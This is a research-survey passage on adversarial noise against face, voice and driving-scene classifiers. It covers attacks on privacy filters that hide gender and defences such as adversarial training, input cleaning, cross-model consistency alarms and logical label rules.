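A filter that makes a classifier wrong every time doesn't hide a yes-or-no attribute from someone who knows about the filter. On MUCT, another collection of faces, Chhabra and colleagues' noise made the gender classifier call every man a woman and every woman a man, so reversing its answers would make them all correct. PrivacyNet has a milder form of the same weakness where its equal error rates exceed 60%. The observer has to know that a filter was used, and Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022) study how to detect this in *PrivacyProber*.

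A classifier retrained on filtered data could learn on its own to recover the attribute the filter hides. If a filter always pushes photographs of men towards "woman", the noise marks them as men, just as unlearnable noise marks each image with its label, and networks learn such links easily. Neither Chhabra and colleagues nor Mirjalili and colleagues report testing their filters against retrained classifiers. Terhörst, Huber and colleagues propose evaluating every filter against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts to it.

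RASO avoids marking the data in this way by pushing everyone towards the same neutral point. Qu and colleagues compared it with an older sex filter by Noé and colleagues and with a voice anonymiser, using a fixed sex classifier and then one retrained on filtered speech:

| System | Equal error rate, fixed classifier | Equal error rate, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Noé and colleagues' filter | 36.88% | 16.37% |
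| Voice anonymiser | 48.56% | 32.15% |
| RASO | 55.38% | 47.25% |

Retraining undid much of the older filter's protection but had little effect on RASO's. The test used recordings of only 40 people, so RASO's advantage needs confirmation on more voices.

Even if a filter removes every direct trace of an attribute, an observer can still infer it from a correlated attribute that the filter preserves. If both are balanced yes-or-no attributes with a correlation of 0.6, anyone who can read the preserved one can guess the hidden one with 80% accuracy. With three such preserved attributes, each agreeing with the hidden one independently of the others, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A filter can prevent this only by damaging the preserved attributes or breaking their link with the hidden one. For example, Chhabra and colleagues hid gender but kept "heavy makeup" readable. Where nearly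 everyone wearing heavy makeup is a woman, an observer can infer the gender of those who wear it.

In *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (2021), Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues recovered hidden gender from protected face templates by using the face matching that the protection had preserved. They took faces whose gender they knew and protected their templates with the same method as the target's. They then compared the target with all of these templates and looked at the genders of the closest matches. This works because faces that get high similarity scores from a matcher usually have the same gender, and a method that preserves matching preserves much of that similarity.

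They tried the attack on two methods of protecting templates. PFRNet learns to separate gender from identity, and PE-MIU cuts the template into blocks and shuffles them. The researchers also retrained four basic classifiers on the protected templates. The table gives the range of the best gender accuracies across different pairs of photograph collections:

| Method | Classifier on unprotected templates | Retrained classifier on protected templates | Similarity attack |
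|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | 91–97% | 63–86% | 73–84% |
| PE-MIU | 89–98% | 58–71% | 83–94% |

Osorio-Roig and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers can't reliably recover gender from the protected templates. That is reasonable for PE-MIU, but one retrained classifier reached 86% on PFRNet. Gender seemed fairly well hidden in the PE-MIU templates when tested with retrained classifiers, but the similarity attack recovered most of it. A retrained classifier's failure to recover gender is therefore weak evidence of privacy.

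The researchers say the attack also applies to filters that alter the photograph itself, though they didn't test any. PrivacyNet may be vulnerable to a simpler attack. Its designers require filtered photographs to match unfiltered ones of the same person, so an observer who finds an unfiltered photograph can see the hidden attributes in it.

Recent work on faces has not closed these gaps. *Enhancing Privacy in Face Analytics Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) states that existing methods reduce attribute leakage, but not to the level of a random guess. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) reports that age, gender and skin colour remain visible in faces regenerated from protected templates.

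Attackers who adapt also weaken voice filters. When Deng and colleagues gave the attacker a copy of V-Cloak to process the comparison recordings, the average equal error rate fell from 46.1% to 26.5%. For a version that imitates a secret target voice, the rate was 42.6%, and it fell to 36.5% if the attacker knew that voice. In the 2025 comparison, storing recordings at lower precision cut the newer filter's equal error rate from 46.79% to 7.63%, but also made the speech sound worse. Panariello and colleagues found that one noise-removal method, trained on speech with adversarial noise, almost completely undid their protection at limits up to 0.3.

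The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a series of public contests for voice anonymisers, tests them against attackers that adapt. *Listen to the Features* (2026) explains that the attacker in the 2026 contest trains a speaker recogniser specifically for the anonymiser under evaluation. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that the highest equal error rate, close to 50%, came from a system that transcribes the speech and reads the transcript in a synthetic voice. Such a system can preserve the words while discarding most of the other information in the voice.

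Privacy scores also fall as attackers improve. *LiveAnon* (2026) reports results from the 2024 and 2026 tests separately because the newer attacker is stronger. Panariello and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 30.26% for the B4 anonymiser against the 2024 attacker and 14.33% for the same anonymiser against the 2026 one.

Preserved attributes can also help identify a speaker. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) finds that profiles combining gender, age, accent and profession remain a privacy risk, even when software infers them from anonymised speech and gets some of the attributes wrong. *VoxGuard* (2025) argues that some attributes of a voice are so entangled that a filter can't change one without changing the others.

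## What can the operators of the other classifiers do?

An operator whose classifier isn't the target usually doesn't know that anyone has altered the input, or which classifier the noise is meant to fool. The operator can still make the classifier less sensitive to noise, or check inputs for signs of tampering and reject suspicious ones. Both approaches reduce accuracy, add computing time or leave some inputs unclassified.

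### Training a classifier to resist noise

In principle, adversarial training also protects a classifier against noise aimed at other classifiers. It prepares the classifier for the most harmful noise of a given size, and noise of that size aimed at another classifier can't do more harm. In the earlier linear example, noise of length 1 aimed at the first classifier lowered the second one's score by 0.645, while noise aimed directly at the second would have lowered it by 1. If the second classifier had classified the input correctly by a margin above 1, neither noise would have changed its answer.

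Belavadi and colleagues tried this on their four face concepts. They couldn't reach reasonable accuracy for gender and "pretty" with the ResNet50 design from their main experiments, so they switched to another design, MobileNet. The table gives accuracy on unaltered photographs and under PGD noise aimed at the classifier itself:

| Classifier | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, adversarially trained | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarially trained |
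|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.85% | 97.29% | 0% | 42.57% |
| Glasses | 99.60% | 93.04% | 0.75% | 6.96% |
| Pretty | 81.58% | 76.35% | 0% | 47.99% |
| Age | 88.13% | 79.66% | 0% | 25.34% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 1.6 to 8.5 points, and every classifier was still wrong more than half the time under attack. The glasses result is weak evidence about the method, because that classifier may never have learned to recognise glasses.

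Noise aimed at any one classifier still harmed the others, but adversarially trained classifiers generally lost less accuracy. Deliberate protection also had a weaker effect on them: it usually still worked, but it rarely raised their accuracy above its original level, whereas it often did so for ordinary classifiers. Harm and protection both depend on how far small pixel changes can move a classifier's score, so training that limits this movement should weaken both. Adversarial training therefore suits an operator who wants the classifier to behave as it did in testing.

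The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that the benefit for non-attacked tasks depends on the size of the noise. They attacked three tasks in turn on each of two datasets, which gives twelve measurements of damage to non-attacked tasks at each L∞ budget. At 2/255, the adversarially trained networks did worse than the ordinary ones on all twelve. At 4/255 and 8/255, they did better on all twelve. Here are the scores for two tasks on the Cityscapes street scenes under noise aimed at a third, disparity:

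| L∞ budget | Segmentation, ordinary | Segmentation, trained | Part segmentation, ordinary | Part segmentation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.47 | 33.69 | 42.05 | 37.34 |
| 4/255 | 25.82 | 34.41 | 26.68 | 38.24 |
| 8/255 | 16.05 | 32.80 | 14.18 | 36.69 |

As with the indoor photographs, the study lists the same scores on unaltered images for both networks, here 54.20 for segmentation. If the trained network had really scored 54.20, the faintest noise would have lowered its score by about 20 points, and noise four times as large would have lowered it by less than one point more. More likely, the trained network scored well below 54.20 on unaltered images, and the researchers repeated the ordinary network's scores as a reference. Its true score was probably at least 40.59, its score under faint noise aimed at part segmentation. So at 2/255, adversarial training may have taken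 away more accuracy than it preserved.

The uncertain baseline also affects the results for selective perturbation. Guo and colleagues report that the trained networks' scores on protected tasks stayed at or above the listed scores. If the networks' real baseline scores were lower than those listed, the noise was improving performance on the protected tasks, not just preserving it. Training did limit the harm to the target. In a selective attack on disparity at 8/255, the error reached 122.42 in the trained network and 1,008.44 in the ordinary one.

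RobustDet, an alternative to adversarial training, can also make a detector perform worse on unaltered images. It estimates whether an image has been altered, adjusts the network's filters accordingly and tries to reconstruct the clean image. When Chen and colleagues added it to an object detector, the detector's score under attack rose only from 0.18 to 6.2, while its score on unaltered images fell from 30.2 to 19.8. They think better training settings could improve both results.

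Hardening may also have a drawback when many operators do it. Adversarially trained classifiers tend to share more of their remaining sensitive directions than ordinary classifiers do, so noise that fools one may be more likely to fool the others.

### Cleaning the input

Input purification means processing an image or recording to remove noise before it reaches a classifier. The simplest methods are compression and blurring, and more elaborate ones use a neural network to reconstruct the clean input. An operator doesn't need to know which classifier the noise was aimed at, and one cleaning step can serve several classifiers.

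How much blurring or compression hurts performance depends heavily on the task. Slight blurring badly hurt object detection in Sobh and colleagues' fisheye-camera network, while even heavy blurring or compression did little harm to the heads built on DINOv2.

The clearest evidence that cleaning can work comes from speech, where one noise-removal method almost completely undid the protective noise that Panariello and colleagues had added to recordings. That test used the model the noise was meant to fool, and the answers of non-attacked classifiers may be easier to restore. Suppose noise of length 4 targets a linear classifier with a margin of 1. A second classifier has a margin of 0.5, and the cosine between their weights is 0.3. If the cleaning step shrinks the noise evenly, it must remove 75% to restore the first classifier's answer but only 58% to restore the second's. A method that fails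 to restore the attacked classifier's answer could therefore still restore the other's. If the cosine were above 0.5, however, the second classifier would need more cleaning than the first.

Cleaning affects a privacy filter in the same way as an attacker's noise. An operator who removes noise to restore an age classifier's accuracy may also expose the gender that someone used the noise to hide.

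### Removing what the classifiers have in common

An operator can also try to stop noise from spreading by training on photographs in which the operator's own concept is unrelated to the others. In the earlier model with two features, removing the correlation from both classifiers' training data eliminated the damage from L2 noise. But the classifiers may belong to different companies, and one company can change only its own. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy for a correlation of 0.6, an error variance of 1 and noise of length 1 aimed at the first:

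| Classifiers trained without the correlation | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Only the second | 84.1% | 77.7% |
| Only the first | 86.5% | 82.6% |
| Both | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If only the second operator uses decorrelated training, its classifier loses 2.4 points on ordinary images and gains less than one point on altered ones. The attacked classifier still uses the second concept's feature as a proxy, so noise aimed at that classifier still disturbs the feature. The second operator would gain more if the attacked classifier's operator removed the correlation instead. In this model, decorrelated training works much better when the operators coordinate.

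A company that runs all the labels in one system can coordinate them itself. Yang and colleagues designed a training penalty that does this, but it greatly reduces accuracy on rare labels. They tested it on linear and deep classifiers, but their attack tried to flip as many labels as possible, so the results don't isolate damage to labels that an attacker wasn't targeting. To measure that damage, the company could attack one label at a time and compare how often the others flip with and without the penalty.

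Operators can also limit the spread by using different backbones, because each design may amplify different changes in the image. In Chen and colleagues' driving experiment, noise aimed at a ResNet50 detector did far less damage to the Swin models than to other ResNet50 models. Using different backbones needn't reduce accuracy on ordinary images, since the six detectors in that study all scored between 28.7 and 31.8.

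The main drawback of separate backbones is the extra computation. Suppose a backbone needs 80 units of computing time per image and each output section needs 5. Four tasks would need 100 units with one backbone, 180 with two and 340 with four. With two backbones, a designer could put the tasks whose simultaneous failure would be most dangerous on different backbones.

Different backbones offer little protection against someone who attacks both models on purpose. Chen and colleagues tested a detector with a transformer backbone alongside a ResNet50 segmenter. Noise aimed at the detector cut the segmenter's score from 19.8 to 7.1, and noise aimed at the segmenter cut the detector's score from 29.8 to 18.2. Noise aimed at both cut the detector's score to 0.12 and the segmenter's to 0.37.

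### Disagreement as an alarm

An operator who runs two models on the same image can check whether their outputs agree. Chen and colleagues built an alarm that compares an object detector's boxes with an instance segmenter's outlines. Two results match if they have the same label and similar enough positions. For example, the regions' overlap might have to be at least half of the total area they cover.

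The researchers calculate the share of the detector's objects that match and the share of the segmenter's objects that match, then take the harmonic mean. The resulting consistency score simplifies to

C = 2M / (D + S)

where M is the number of matches, D is the number of objects the detector reports and S is the number the segmenter reports. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 if nothing matches.

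Suppose the detector finds 10 objects in a clean street scene and the segmenter finds 8 of the same objects. The score is 16/18, or 0.89. Noise then makes the detector report 30 objects, most of them imaginary, while the segmenter reports 10, and only 4 match. The score falls to 8/40, or 0.2. An alarm set to go off below 0.5 would flag only the second image, and no one would need to know what was really in the street.

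The score is undefined for an image in which neither model detects anything, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This happens when the road is empty, but it would also happen if noise hid every object from both models. The operator would need another check for that case, such as a comparison with the previous video frames.

Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of their six detectors and five segmenters, using the altered images from their driving experiment. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Every pairing scored above 85%, most scored above 95%, and the best reached 99.9%.

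The alarm works better when the noise affects the models differently. Noise aimed at a ResNet50 detector also ruined the output of a ResNet50 segmenter, but the detector's output contained many more false objects, especially riders and motorcycles. Because the two models made different errors, few of their objects matched.

This conflicts with using different backbones, because models with similar ResNet backbones suffered the most collateral damage but gave the best alarms. When the backbones differed, the non-attacked model kept more of its correct output, some of which could still match the other model's, so the score fell less. Backbone differences don't fully explain the weaker alarms, since one of the less effective pairs included Mask2Former, which reported many false objects even on clean images.

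Fainter noise was also harder to detect. An operator can't tell from the ROC-AUC, even a high one, how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the threshold. A system that checks 20 images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them would raise 720 false alarms an hour, so a car would probably need to detect several suspicious frames before reacting.

If a car already runs both models, the alarm adds little computation. The detector and segmenter together took up 350 MB and processed 20 images a second, compared with 643 MB and 11 images a second for the detector with RobustDet. Chen and colleagues also report detection rates of 99.9% for the alarm and 19% for RobustDet, but the alarm only had to flag an altered image, whereas RobustDet's output had to be close enough to the correct objects. The alarm doesn't supply the correct answer, so the car still needs a safe response, such as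 relying on another sensor.

In a road test, the researchers printed an altered stop sign designed to fool the detector. At distances of 25 and 20 metres the detector failed, but the segmenter still identified the sign and the system logged an alert. The alarm can therefore work outside a digital simulation, though one sign isn't enough to estimate how reliably.

### Noise that keeps the outputs consistent

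An attacker who knows about the alarm can try to make the models wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues tested this by designing noise that harmed both models while also rewarding similar outputs. They used the pair with different backbones described above:

| Noise | Detector score | Segmenter score | Average consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Aimed at the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
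| Aimed at the segmenter | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Aimed at both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Aimed at both, with outputs kept consistent | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The last attack made the images look much less suspicious, but still cut the detector's score by 96% and the segmenter's by 86%. The alarm still worked well, with a ROC-AUC of 95% at the setting that put the most emphasis on consistency. This result doesn't establish a minimum level of performance for the alarm, because the researchers say their attack could be improved, and the attacker gave up very little damage to gain consistency.

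Selective perturbation can make this alarm more effective. If the noise fools the detector but leaves the segmenter's output intact, that output still shows the real objects, and comparing the two reveals the detector's errors. The same could happen when noise corrupts depth estimates but not segmentation. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier defence that compares the edges in those two outputs, since the edge of a car should usually appear in both.

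Selective perturbation can also remove the evidence of tampering. If errors in a glasses classifier were the only sign of an attack on a gender classifier, keeping the glasses classifier accurate removes that sign. A wrong gender doesn't contradict a correct answer about glasses, because gender doesn't determine whether a person wears them. An alarm based on disagreement needs outputs that constrain each other, and it is most useful when the attacker can't alter one without creating a visible conflict.

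### Rejecting impossible combinations of labels

When classifiers recognise logically linked concepts, the operator can reject answers that break the rules. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, illustrate this with four labels and four rules:

- every cat is an animal
- every motorbike is a vehicle
- no vehicle is an animal
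- every image shows at least one of the four

The method uses the classifier's scores, which range from 0 to 1, to calculate a penalty for each rule. For "every cat is an animal", the penalty is the cat score multiplied by one minus the animal score. Suppose noise makes a photograph of a motorbike score 0.9 for "cat", 0.2 for "animal", 0.1 for "motorbike" and 0.8 for "vehicle". The penalty for the cat rule is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The penalty for being both a vehicle and an animal is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The other two rules add about 0.03, bringing the total to 0.91, far above what a clear photograph of a motorbike would normally produce.

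The system rejects an image if its total penalty exceeds a threshold. Melacci and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejected 10% of clean validation images, which is a lot for a busy service. Operators can also use the penalties in training, including on unlabeled photographs, to encourage answers that follow the rules. Neither step requires examples of adversarial noise, and an operator can add the rejection test to a classifier that is already trained.

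Melacci and colleagues report that the rules help to detect adversarial noise, especially if the attacker doesn't know them. An attacker who does know them can evade detection by using larger noise. They say it is still unclear how hard the rules would be to infer in practice, but many would be easy to guess, such as that a cat is an animal. Public databases such as WordNet list thousands of similar relations. The attack in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* uses such relations to change linked labels together, so a check of the label hierarchy can fail to detect it.

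Rules also miss damage that is consistent. If noise that hides a bicycle also makes the "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" classifiers answer "no", all three answers are wrong but they don't contradict one another. Similarly, if classifiers of handwritten digits check for "zero", "even" and "five or more", three of the eight combinations of answers are impossible, and all three include "zero". Noise that makes a 0 look odd to the "even" classifier may therefore cause a contradiction, but noise that makes a 3 look even produces the valid answers for a 2 or a 4.

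*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) finds the same limit with backdoor attacks, which teach a network during training to give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a hidden trigger. The study tested systems in which a neural network recognises concepts and logical rules derive the final answer. The rules could reject an answer that broke them, but an attacker could still produce a wrong answer that they allowed. The network still learned the trigger, so the rules blocked some of the effects without making the network more resistant. Adversarial noise works differently, but a rule that checks only the outputs would also miss wrong answers that it allows.

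Such a test would not help the face classifiers in Belavadi and colleagues' experiments, because gender, glasses, age group and prettiness can occur in any combination. Rules offer more protection when valid combinations differ in more attributes. In the face system that Chen and Zhao designed, any two groups differed in at least four attributes, so noise had to change at least two before another group could match as well as the correct one.
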